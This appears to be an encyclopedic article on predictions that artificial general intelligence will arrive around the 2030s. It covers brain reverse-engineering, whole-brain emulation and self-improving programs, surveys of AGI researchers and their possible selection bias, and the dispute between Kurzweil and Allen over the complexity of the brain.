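# Forecasts of artificial general intelligence in the 2030s by reverse-engineering the brain or by self-improving systems

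## What the forecasts claimed and who made them

Since the 1990s, some computer scientists, inventors and neuroscientists have predicted that machines will match people in general intelligence by about the 2030s. Their dates range from shortly before 2030 to 2050. Most expect that either researchers will study the human brain closely enough to build an equivalent or even a copy, or somebody will write a program that improves itself until it is as capable as the people who wrote it.

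Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a machine that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. "Human-level AI" is an older name for roughly the same thing. Wang and Goertzel, two computer scientists who have edited several of the field's books, describe AGI research as treating intelligence as a general-purpose capability that carries over to fundamentally new areas. They leave the precise definition for the field to work out. Wang (2007) explains in *Artificial General Intelligence* that the aim is a system with the potential to solve a problem in any domain, provided it gets the right experience first. Critics have sometimes misread "general" as meaning able to do everything.

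An AGI researcher is someone whose stated aim is to build general intelligence, whereas most AI researchers work on particular tasks such as translation or medical diagnosis. The term is imprecise. The 21 experts questioned at a 2009 AGI conference for *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) included a software patent attorney.

### Bars and dates

Forecasters used different thresholds for AGI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked respondents about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defined AGI as computer programs that could perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human. On a plain reading, Davidson's definition is stricter, because it requires a machine to match even the best physicists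 and novelists.

Goertzel and colleagues asked their respondents about four milestones: passing the Turing test, in which a machine converses by text well enough to be mistaken for a person; solving problems as well as a third-grader; doing Nobel-quality science; and surpassing human ability. The respondents agreed that the superhuman machine would come last, or at the same time as the others, but they disagreed about the order of the other three. One respondent thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test has to hide whatever it does better than people.

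A timeline forecast is a prediction that names a year, a decade or a probability by year for the arrival of AGI. To compare such forecasts, people usually quote the median year. For a single forecaster this is the year by which he or she thinks AGI is as likely as not to exist, and for a group it is the middle answer. The median need not be the year for which a forecaster is best known. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he tried to be more exact, he found that 2025 was his mode, the single most likely year, and that his expected value, the average weighted by probability, was 2028. At the end of 2011 he kept both figures and gave the shape of the curve as log-normal, which means lopsided, with a long tail of later dates. On a log-normal curve the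 median lies between the mode and the mean:

$$\ln(\text{median}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\ln(\text{mode}) + \tfrac{2}{3}\ln(\text{mean})$$

Counting from 2011, a mode of 14 years and a mean of 17 give a median of just under 16, so 2025, 2028 and about 2027 are all fair summaries of the same forecast. The gap can be far wider in a group's answers, because a few very distant dates raise the mean. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081.

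Forecasts for the same year can also refer to different machines. Legg now gives even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He uses the term for an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, also pointed to 2028 in a 2023 talk titled "AGI is 5 Years Away!". But according to a summary by the Stiles-Nicholson Brain Institute at Florida Atlantic University, he argued in the talk that large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) fall short of genuine autonomy. Autonomy had been part of his idea of AGI from the start. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, a chapter from the 2000s, Pennachin and Goertzel call for software that controls itself, with "its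 own thoughts, worries, feelings". An assistant that did ordinary office work on request but had no aims of its own could therefore fulfil Legg's forecast for 2028 without fulfilling Goertzel's. Legg also sets a higher bar, "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, up to creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, which would mean between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028.

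### How "AGI" became the name of a field

The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted to build thinking machines. According to Wang, mainstream researchers gradually turned to special-purpose programs during the 1970s and 1980s, partly because general intelligence had proved so hard to build. Pennachin and Goertzel called such programs "narrow AI". Typical examples played chess, diagnosed diseases, did algebra or proved theorems. Most people in the field assumed that progress on these separate problems would add up to general intelligence. Pennachin and Goertzel doubted this, arguing that the best way to build one ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside a complete mind. They also admitted that work on AGI had "a bit of a bad reputation", as if researchers were designing perpetual motion machines.

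In about 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on general-purpose AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he knew this title was too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but preferred it to the alternatives. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and writer on the future, was then using "strong AI" for much the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that this implied every existing program was "weak", and that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really do. Peter Voss, who contributed a chapter to the book, says instead in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) that he, Goertzel and Legg coined the term together.

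Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the term "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future arms races. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace a person in essentially any industrial or military operation. They did not have to be modeled on the brain or be conscious. Goertzel learned of the paper only some years after the book had popularized the term.

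A small community formed around the name "artificial general intelligence". Wang counts about 40 researchers at its first workshop, in 2006. The group started its own conferences in 2008 and its own journal in 2009, because mainstream AI researchers did not accept its view of the subject. In December 2012, its meeting in Oxford and a companion conference on the impacts of AGI together drew 111 people. Müller and Bostrom, who hosted the meeting, still described those pursuing general AI directly as a "small minority", and said that for most AI research the general goal had become only a long-term guiding idea. The AGI Conference's organisers present their project as a return to the field's beginnings, and their *Artificial General Intelligence* page opens with the original hope of building "thinking machines".

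The term AGI has since spread beyond the researchers who introduced it. Wang complains that many people, following the press and the large companies, now equate AGI with large language models. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that some prominent computer scientists think AGI has already arrived.

### Learning from the brain, copying it, or going round it

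*Brain reverse-engineering* means finding out how the brain computes and building machines on the same principles, without copying any particular brain. Pennachin and Goertzel cite Stephen Grossberg, who modelled separate brain mechanisms for tasks such as perceiving shapes, following motion and processing speech. In the visual cortex, for example, one stream learns to recognise what an object is while another learns where it is, and the two interact. An engineer who understood that division of labour could reuse it in a machine with no biological wiring. Pennachin and Goertzel thought somebody might eventually combine such partial models into a complete design.

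*Whole-brain emulation* means scanning a brain in detail and running a model of it that behaves as the original would. The most extreme version is a digital copy accurate down to the atoms. Pennachin and Goertzel called this an "almost sure" way to get AGI, since the human brain is already a working example, but said it would need scanners and computers far beyond any then available. Following Kurzweil, they extrapolated improvements in both and judged that somebody might plausibly try it around 2030–2050. Most proposals model the brain only down to its neurons and the connections between them. Neuroscientists call a map of these a connectome.

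Emulation is appealing because the copyist would need to know only what is in the brain and how each part behaves, not why the brain works. Reverse-engineering requires that understanding but can be done without scanning a person. In practice there is no sharp line between the two, because a modeller always has to decide how much detail to keep. The levels of detail range from atoms, through simulated neurons, to the brain's overall architecture. The most abstract programs imitate the mind as psychologists describe it and ignore the brain altogether. The difficulty with very detailed models, according to Wang, is that some biological details may be neither possible nor necessary to reproduce.

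A *self-improving architecture* is a program designed to change its own code or learning methods so that it gets better at its tasks, including improving itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a contributor to the same book, called his version a "Seed AI". It would modify its own code step by step to reach increasingly high levels of intelligence. Jürgen Schmidhuber's OOPS, also in the book, searches through possible programs for ones that solve a problem. It belongs to a line of work in which theorists first mathematically define a procedure that is provably intelligent in general but hopelessly impractical, then look for practical approximations. Pennachin and Goertzel note that OOPS draws very little on knowledge of human intelligence.

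"Self-improvement" can also mean learning from experience, which is more modest than a program rewriting its own code. AERA, which Wang lists among the active projects, starts from a small amount of hand-written code and improves by accumulating models of its own experience, within limits that its designers set. Its developers also call this recursive self-improvement. A forecast based on self-improving machines may therefore rely on a program that redesigns itself completely or on one that simply keeps learning.

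Many forecasters combined the routes. Engineers first build a machine of about human ability, perhaps by borrowing from the brain. Such a machine can do an engineer's work, including work on AI, so it can help design its successor. The successor is a somewhat better engineer and designs a still better one. If each improvement speeds up the next, the result is an *intelligence explosion*, which remains hypothetical. Gubrud had already described most of this sequence in 1997, and he added that a machine can be copied, whereas a new human engineer needs a 20-year education.

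The two routes do not always fit together. Yudkowsky thought that a design too close to the human brain might be unable to exploit the advantages of being digital, such as being able to inspect and alter its own workings. Goertzel's first system, Webmind, drew heavily on the brain, but he moved away from that approach as he and his colleagues found that other methods ran more efficiently on the computers they had.

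Forecasts that combine the routes also have more than one date. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, AI to start improving itself during the 2030s, and the "Singularity" to arrive in about 2045. He uses that word for the point at which people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence millions of times. He expects human-level AI before the 2030s, while other forecasters expect it during that decade.

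### The forecasters

The best-known forecasts come from eight people, of whom only Legg, Goertzel and Schmidhuber are AGI researchers in the strict sense.

Kurzweil first published his 2029 date in 1999 and has held to it since. He sets a high bar, because he thinks a machine able to pass a demanding Turing test would by then exceed the best humans in most fields.

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the growth of computing power with the capacity of the brain. Gubrud cited Moravec's 1988 work for the claim that computers would equal brains, at equal cost, within a few decades.

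Legg expected the design of an AGI to draw partly on the brain. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he guessed that within ten years layered learning systems would be powerful enough to fill the role of the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, in an AGI.

Goertzel found the argument that a brain could be copied around 2030–2050 reasonably convincing, but he himself worked on Novamente, a program that combines several methods.

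Schmidhuber is the main representative of self-improvement among them, with programs that search for better programs.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a technical roadmap in 2008 that set out what whole-brain emulation would require in scanning, modelling and computing power.

The neuroscientist Henry Markram led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which aimed to simulate brain tissue on a computer using measurements of its cells.

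## What AGI researchers told surveys

The eight best-known forecasters all chose to publish their dates. Between 2009 and 2013, several people also surveyed groups of AGI researchers about when they expected human-level AI, and the median answers fell between about 2030 and 2040. The samples were small, and most came from AGI conferences.

### The AGI-09 survey

Goertzel and colleagues questioned 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington in March 2009. Eleven worked at universities, six as PhD students, and all but four said they were actively doing AI research. For each of the four milestones, they gave a best guess of when a machine would reach it, and the years by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident that one would have.

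AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reports in *AGI-09 Survey* that the median years for passing the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) gives the AGI-09 survey's 50% years as 2030 for solving problems as well as a third-grader and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version of the survey, reports strong disagreement about the timing of key milestones. By a blogger's count from Goertzel and colleagues' published chart, 15 of the 21 respondents expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s, and nine thought no machine would ever surpass human ability. Respondents may also have had different versions of the Turing test in mind. Some asked how long the conversation would last, and the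 surveyors told them to assume an hour rather than five minutes, because a simple chatbot might fool a judge for five minutes.

The respondents also considered what would happen if AGI research received $100 billion a year, although a typing error made the figure $1 billion on some of the forms. This changed their predicted dates by only a few years. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, and that money would not speed these up. Several expected so much money to slow the work down by turning scholars into administrators. Several pointed to well-funded projects that had relied on one approach and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme. They preferred modest grants to many groups.

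Goertzel and colleagues took these answers as sincere, because AGI researchers stood to gain most from the money. This isn't entirely convincing, since many respondents feared that funders would choose the wrong projects, in which case they might have gained nothing. At least one respondent, whom Goertzel and colleagues quoted, was more optimistic about what money could do. He wrote on his own blog that a well-designed project could almost certainly reach human-level AGI in ten years for $2–4 billion. The project would start many teams with $10–30 million each, then shift funds towards whichever did best.

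The respondents chose among methods including neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded store of knowledge. No specific technique won more than a few supporters, although probability theory did best. A strong majority preferred an "integrative" design, which combines several methods in one system. Some respondents may have been inclined to agree with Goertzel, because he was building such a system himself and their answers were not anonymous. An integrative design doesn't belong to any single route, because its builders can take some parts from neuroscience and others from elsewhere.

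Two years later Goertzel and the writer James Barrat emailed two questions to people who had attended AGI-11. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports 60 replies from more than 200 registrations. Nearly half of respondents expected AGI before 2030, and nearly 90% before 2100.

### The same questions for four groups

None of this shows whether AGI researchers differed from other AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom put identical questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a new term for a machine that could carry out most human professions, because "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" might have associated the questionnaire with one camp. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents then picked the years, from 2012 to 5000, by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of such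 a machine, or ticked "never".

| Group | Answered | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AGI conferences, Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

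The AGI group's median date for a 50% chance was eight to ten years earlier than the other groups' medians, but the groups hardly differed on the date for a 10% chance. The AGI group also supplied 72 of the 170 answers, which is why the median for the whole poll was 2040 even though no other group's median was earlier than 2048. The 2040 figure therefore largely reflects the views of participants in the AGI conferences rather than those of AI experts in general.

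The gap between the AGI group and the most-cited authors nearly disappears when means are used instead of medians. The mean 50% year was 2073 for the AGI group and 2072 for the most-cited authors, though very late answers distort these means. The medians leave out everyone who ticked "never". Only seven people did so at the 50% mark, but 28 did at the 90% mark, so the 90% years in the table are too early to represent all respondents.

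Other polls of the period gave similar dates. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) compares these polls with much larger ones that came later, and finds that in every survey before 2016, the median year given for a 50% chance of AGI fell between 2035 and 2050. AGI researchers' dates were at the early end of this fairly narrow range.

### Which routes they expected to work

Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose several of 17 options. The four groups differed significantly only on whole-brain emulation, which was chosen by 46% of the AGI group (about 33 people) and none of the most-cited authors.

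That zero comes from only 29 of the hundred authors, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. If ten of the hundred had favoured emulation, a random 29 would have missed all ten only about 3% of the time. The AGI group's enthusiasm is harder to interpret because its members had just met in Oxford, where Sandberg and Bostrom had published their roadmap for emulation four years before. People interested in that work had more reason to attend.

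Müller and Bostrom published only combined figures for the other options. Across all groups, 39.6% of respondents chose artificial neural networks, 37.3% faster computing hardware and 35.5% large-scale datasets. Large language models later combined all three. The lack of significant differences between groups suggests that the AGI group chose these options about as often as everyone else did. If so, more of its members had hopes for copying a brain than for any one of the three.

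Learning from the brain without copying it was popular in all the groups. Of the respondents, 42.0% chose "algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience", and the same share chose architectures that combine several mental abilities in one system. Only cognitive science ranked higher, at 47.9%, while 32.5% chose methods that nobody had yet discovered.

The list had no entry for a program that improves itself. The closest evidence is a later question about how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions once high-level machine intelligence existed. The AGI group's median probability that this would happen within 30 years was 90%, against 50% among the most-cited authors. The medians for two years were 15% and 5%, so even the AGI group mostly did not expect a very fast intelligence explosion.

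Sandberg and Bostrom had asked about routes more directly in January 2011, when they polled 35 people at a machine intelligence conference run by their institute. They asked about a machine that could substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those needing scientific creativity or social skills, which was a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's. The median years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Of the 32 who said how closely the first one would resemble a human brain, eight expected something extremely close to biology, such as an emulation, twelve expected a design substantially inspired by the brain, and twelve expected a completely artificial one. With so few answers, this is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

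The same respondents could name a milestone that would convince them human-level AI was at most five years away. Several named the emulation of a mouse, dog or monkey brain. One named agreement that scientists understood the core algorithms of the human brain, and another named an AI as good as a human AI researcher. Respondents who expected human-level AI around the same time named quite different milestones.

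### Why AGI researchers gave earlier dates

Alexander Kruel's interviews show a wider gap between AGI researchers and others than Müller and Bostrom's poll does. Kruel, who wrote on the forum LessWrong, interviewed 37 experts in 2011 and 2012. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, he asked them by what years they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming favourable political and economic conditions. This is a lower bar in one respect, since the machine need not be able to do other jobs. Twenty people gave all three years, and the medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070. AI Impacts also separated the interviewees by field and found a median of 2031 for AGI researchers and 2062 for other AI researchers.

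AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* applies the same division to a wider collection of public predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median year was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. The dataset records each prediction as the earliest year by which the speaker implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. This can make people's expectations look later than they were, because someone who agreed that AI would exist by 2060 is recorded as predicting 2060 even if they expected it much sooner.

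These two results are not independent, because the collection includes 27 of Kruel's interviewees. AI Impacts classes ten of them as AGI researchers and 13 as other AI researchers, so Kruel's interviews may have supplied as many as ten of the 13 AGI predictions and 13 of the 16 others. Müller and Bostrom's gap of ten years is probably a better measure than 18 or 31, because more people answered the same question at about the same time.

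The gap has two main explanations. One is that AGI researchers work closest to the problem, so they may notice progress before others do. The other is self-selection. People who think human-level AI is near have more reason to make a career of building it, so the field attracts them whether or not they are right.

Self-selection can produce the whole gap even if neither group is better informed. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers have the same evidence and skill but reach different conclusions about when human-level AI will arrive. Those who expect it sooner are more likely to move into AGI research.

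| Expected year | AI researchers | Share who move into AGI | AGI researchers | Other AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 200 | 12% | 24 | 176 |
| 2040 | 200 | 5% | 10 | 190 |
| 2050 | 200 | 2% | 4 | 196 |
| 2060 | 200 | 1% | 2 | 198 |
| 2070 | 200 | 0% | 0 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 960 |

In this example, the median AGI researcher expects human-level AI in 2030, and the median researcher outside AGI expects it in 2050. The median for the whole profession is also 2050, because so few researchers moved into AGI. A survey of all 40 AGI researchers and a representative sample of 40 others would give a median of 2040, ten years earlier than the profession's.

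The AGI researchers in the example might be right about 2030, but their agreement is not evidence for it, because their belief in an early date brought them together.

Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, finds it hard to imagine that selection explains none of the real gap. She adds another possible cause, the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. She also considers whether the pattern of predicted dates could show which explanation is right. For example, if AGI researchers had better information, their dates might cluster more narrowly, while the planning fallacy might shorten every wait by the same proportion. There were so few predictions that all the explanations fit the data about equally well.

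AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that selection bias is probably no larger than the gap between the groups' predictions, which is about two decades in the collected predictions, and that most of the bias should lie with the AGI researchers because they are the smaller group. AI Impacts concedes that it cannot rule out expertise as an explanation for the gap.

Sandberg and Bostrom's poll gives a little evidence on whether expertise or selection explains early dates. If knowledge of AI produced early dates, the AI researchers at their conference should have answered differently from the philosophers there. Sandberg, posting on his blog as Anders3 (2011), reported no real differences between philosophers, AI people and other academics. He suspected that people who answer such surveys tend to share a similar mental model. That fits selection better than expertise, but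 with only 35 respondents, the poll could have missed any difference that wasn't large.

Selection can also happen when people decide whether to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, refused to complete what he called "such a biased questionnaire" when Müller and Bostrom approached him. To see whether sceptics were staying away, they pressed 28 people who had not replied, including 17 from their group of most-cited authors. Three then replied. The two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than that group's median, the opposite of what Müller and Bostrom had feared, but three replies are too few to show whether sceptics were staying away.

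### Public statements and survey answers

People who volunteer predictions may also differ from people who answer surveys. AI Impacts compared the two and found that the median dates from surveys were roughly a decade later than those from public statements by similar people, with differences ranging from zero to about two decades. The comparison was rough and did not control for most other differences between the groups.

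AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why published predictions lean toward early dates. Authors like to publish surprising views. People who expect human-level AI in ten years are also more worried or excited about it than people who expect it in a hundred, so they talk about it more. People who collect predictions can add to the bias by overlooking predictions that something won't happen. In a well-known bet, Kurzweil said a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor said none would, but the collection counted only Kurzweil's side as a prediction.

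AGI researchers' survey answers differ from their public statements by less than a decade. Their median was 2033 in the collected statements, 2040 at AGI-09 and 2031 in Kruel's interviews, although the collected statements also include answers from those interviews. Other groups differed more: the other AI researchers Kruel interviewed gave dates 11 years later than comparable statements, and contributors to reports on emerging technologies, surveyed in 2005, gave dates 23 years later. Correcting AGI researchers' public dates for this bias therefore means adding a few years at most, and the self-selection of optimists into the field is a separate problem.

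### The AI@50 poll

A 2006 poll at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, produced very different results. The conference celebrated the summer project held there in 1956 and aimed to assess AI's progress since then (Moor, 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). Most attendees did not work on AGI. The organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom, who obtained the results, list 123 votes. Fifty people (41%) chose "more than 50 years" and another fifty chose "never". The other 23 (19%) expected such machines by 2056.

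Goertzel and colleagues wrote that the results of their AGI-09 survey broadly agreed with the Dartmouth poll. That is hard to accept, because their median respondent expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2040, while 81% of the Dartmouth votes were for after 2056 or never.

Some of the difference may come from who voted and how they understood the question. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI forecasting, cautioned that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have thought "every aspect of human intelligence" included consciousness. Someone who read it that way could answer "never" because they doubted machines could be conscious, even if they believed machines would one day do any job.

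Answers to another question from the same day support this reading. The organisers asked when scientists would understand the brain's architecture (how its control is organised) well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of 110 voters, only 15 said never. Twenty-seven, about a quarter, expected that understanding within 25 years, by 2031, while nine expected a machine with every aspect of human intelligence by the same date. Most of those who expected scientists to understand the brain well enough by 2031 apparently did not expect engineers to have built such a machine by then.

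## The case that the brain's design will be worked out in time

Kurzweil expected scientists to understand the brain sooner than most voters at AI@50 did. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he argued that researchers would know how the brain works by the late 2020s, that computers would by then be powerful enough to use that knowledge, and that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

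The argument has a hardware half and a software half. The hardware half is mostly arithmetic, so it is easier to check.

### Enough computing power

Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, a question-and-answer summary of his book, estimates that a computer needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do the work of every region of a human brain. He predicted that this much computing power would cost about $1,000 by 2020. He mentions that some estimates are 100 times lower, and others differ by more. But he expected the computing power that a dollar buys to double about every year, so even a hundredfold error, which is fewer than seven doublings, would move that date by less than seven years.

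For human-level AI, one machine has to match one brain. For the singularity, Kurzweil compared all the computers that the world makes in a year with all living human brains. He put the brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is what ten billion people would have at 10¹⁶ each. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the rest of the calculation from the book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. Yearly spending on computation, which was already above $10¹¹, would reach $10¹² by 2030. That is a billion times $1,000, so a year's spending would buy

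$$10^{9} \times 10^{17} = 10^{26}$$

calculations per second, the same as his figure for the whole human race. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy that much.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 buys (calculations per second) | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| A year's spending of $10¹² buys | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all living human brains | Equal | A billion times more |

Kurzweil's figures for the early 2030s vary. In the question-and-answer summary, he says that by 2030 $1,000 will buy a thousand times the power of a human brain, or 10¹⁹. His other figure, 10¹⁷, equals only ten brains. At the higher figure, a year's spending would buy 10²⁸, still within the range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ that AI Impacts takes from the book.

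Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045 because he thinks the events of the early 2030s will not expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why doubling the brainpower on Earth within a year would not be a profound change, and suggests that "a billion times more" makes better sense as an upper limit on when something disruptive should have happened. AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil counts the computers made in one year when he should count all those in use. Correcting this moves the date by only a year, because if output doubles every year, all the computers ever made add up to at most twice the latest year's output.

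A more serious problem is how fast computing would have to improve to reach the mid-2040s figures. Between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, the computation that $1,000 buys would have to grow a billionfold, which means 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. Kurzweil expected growth to speed up, as he explains in Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, but his later figures show at most a slight acceleration. *The Singularity Is Nearer* says that computing power per dollar grew about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016, a doubling every 18 months, and that a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much as when the 2005 book came out, a doubling every 16 months. At the second rate, 30 doublings take 40 years, so even if the early-2030s figures are right, the mid-2040s figures would not be reached until the 2070s. Kurzweil nevertheless kept 2045 in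 the later book.

None of this affects the 2029 forecast much. The forecast requires only one machine that matches one brain, and that machine can cost more than $1,000. A laboratory willing to spend a million dollars would have it ten doublings earlier. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that informed observers mostly accepted his view of the hardware, and that the controversy had moved to the algorithms.

### From brain scans to software

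In the passage that AI Impacts quotes, Kurzweil calls the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and says that the software of intelligence will come from reverse-engineering the brain. He expects it to come in time because the resolution of brain scanners and the databases of scans and models were doubling every year, and researchers were quick to turn new data into working models. He concludes that understanding of the brain should also grow exponentially, a little behind the data.

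By his count, scientists in 2005 had models of a couple of dozen brain regions, including the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons. IBM was building a simulation of about 10,000 neurons from the cortex. He called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

Kurzweil expected engineers to learn the brain's methods and add them to existing AI techniques, not to copy a particular person's brain into a supercomputer. The brain's methods would mainly improve skills such as pattern recognition, where people were still ahead. The resulting machine would keep the advantages of a computer, such as sharing knowledge at electronic speed.

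AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil argues for fast growth in understanding but never measures it in years or compares it with the growth in hardware, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time. If data on the brain doubled every year, it would multiply by about 17 million between 2005 and 2029. Scientists would need ten years of doubling if understanding the brain takes a thousand times as much data as they had in 2005, and 40 years if it takes a trillion times as much. Even a correct estimate of the data needed would not give a date if understanding doesn't grow in proportion to data.

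Kurzweil may have based the year 2029 on trends in hardware. In a talk transcribed on LifeArchitect's page *Ray Kurzweil*, he says he used data on the price of computation to predict in 1999 that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. If so, the account of brain science explains why the software should be ready by a date he had already derived from hardware.

The mid-2020s have passed without effective models of the whole brain, and nobody claims to have the "full understanding of the methods of the human brain" that Kurzweil predicted. *Inventing the Future* (2025), a research plan from the NIH BRAIN Initiative, the US government's main programme for studying the brain, calls a deep, mechanistic understanding of the brain "one of the greatest challenges of our generation", though a body that funds research has reason to stress how much is left to do. In the Big Think interview,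 Kurzweil said scientists would complete the reverse-engineering by 2029, so that version of his prediction has about three years left.

### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who also paid for a brain-research institute in Seattle, disputed the software half of the argument in October 2011. He and the computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote *The Singularity Isn't Near* for MIT Technology Review. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software can come from only three places: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or an equivalent of the brain that engineers build from scratch. They thought none of these was likely by 2045.

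They argued that scientific understanding is slowed by what they called the complexity brake. A passage of theirs in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) says that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. They also argued that knowing the structure is not enough to understand the brain. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with a bird, in which somebody could have a complete diagram of its anatomy and still not know how it flies.

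Kurzweil and Allen's disagreement is easier to see in symbols. Let *U* stand for how much scientists understand about the brain and *R* for how much they need to understand before they can build an equivalent. Suppose *U* doubles *a* times a year and *R* doubles *b* times a year, because each discovery reveals more to explain. Then the number of years until *U* catches up with *R* is

$$t = \frac{\log_2 (R/U)}{a - b}$$

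where *R* and *U* have today's values. If scientists need to know a thousand times what they know now, and their knowledge doubles every year, they need ten years as long as *R* stays fixed. If *R* doubles every two years, they need 20. If *R* also doubles every year, they never catch up. Kurzweil in effect assumes that *b* is zero, while Allen and Greaves think it is large. Nobody has a unit for understanding, so no one can put real numbers into the formula, and AI Impacts concludes that settling the dispute would take better measures of progress in neuroscience.

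Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*. He complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, since he cited only an essay from 2001, and then argued that *R* has a ceiling. The human genome contains about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or 750 million bytes. Much of this is repetition, and Kurzweil estimated that it compresses to about 50 million bytes, of which about half concerns the brain. The resulting 25 million bytes is less than the size of many commercial programs. He concluded that the brain must consist of a moderate number of designs that repeat many times, rather than the trillions of individually designed circuits he took Allen to be implying, and that a scientist who understands one copy of a design understands them all.

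The genome limits how long a description of the newborn brain's design needs to be, at least for someone who also knows how cells read the genome, but not how long scientists will take to find that description or work out what it does. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet centuries of study did not exhaust their consequences. Kurzweil's reply therefore answers the strongest version of the complexity brake by showing that *R* cannot grow forever, but it doesn't show that scientists will reach the ceiling by 2029.

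He also answered the complaint that software improves slowly by citing a production-planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to the speedup, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. This is good evidence that algorithms can improve faster than hardware on a well-defined problem, but weaker evidence about the brain, because the people who improved those algorithms knew from the start exactly what problem they were solving.

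The writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) argued instead, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. This is an argument for whole-brain emulation, and it does not answer the complexity brake objection to Kurzweil, who had promised that people would understand the brain.

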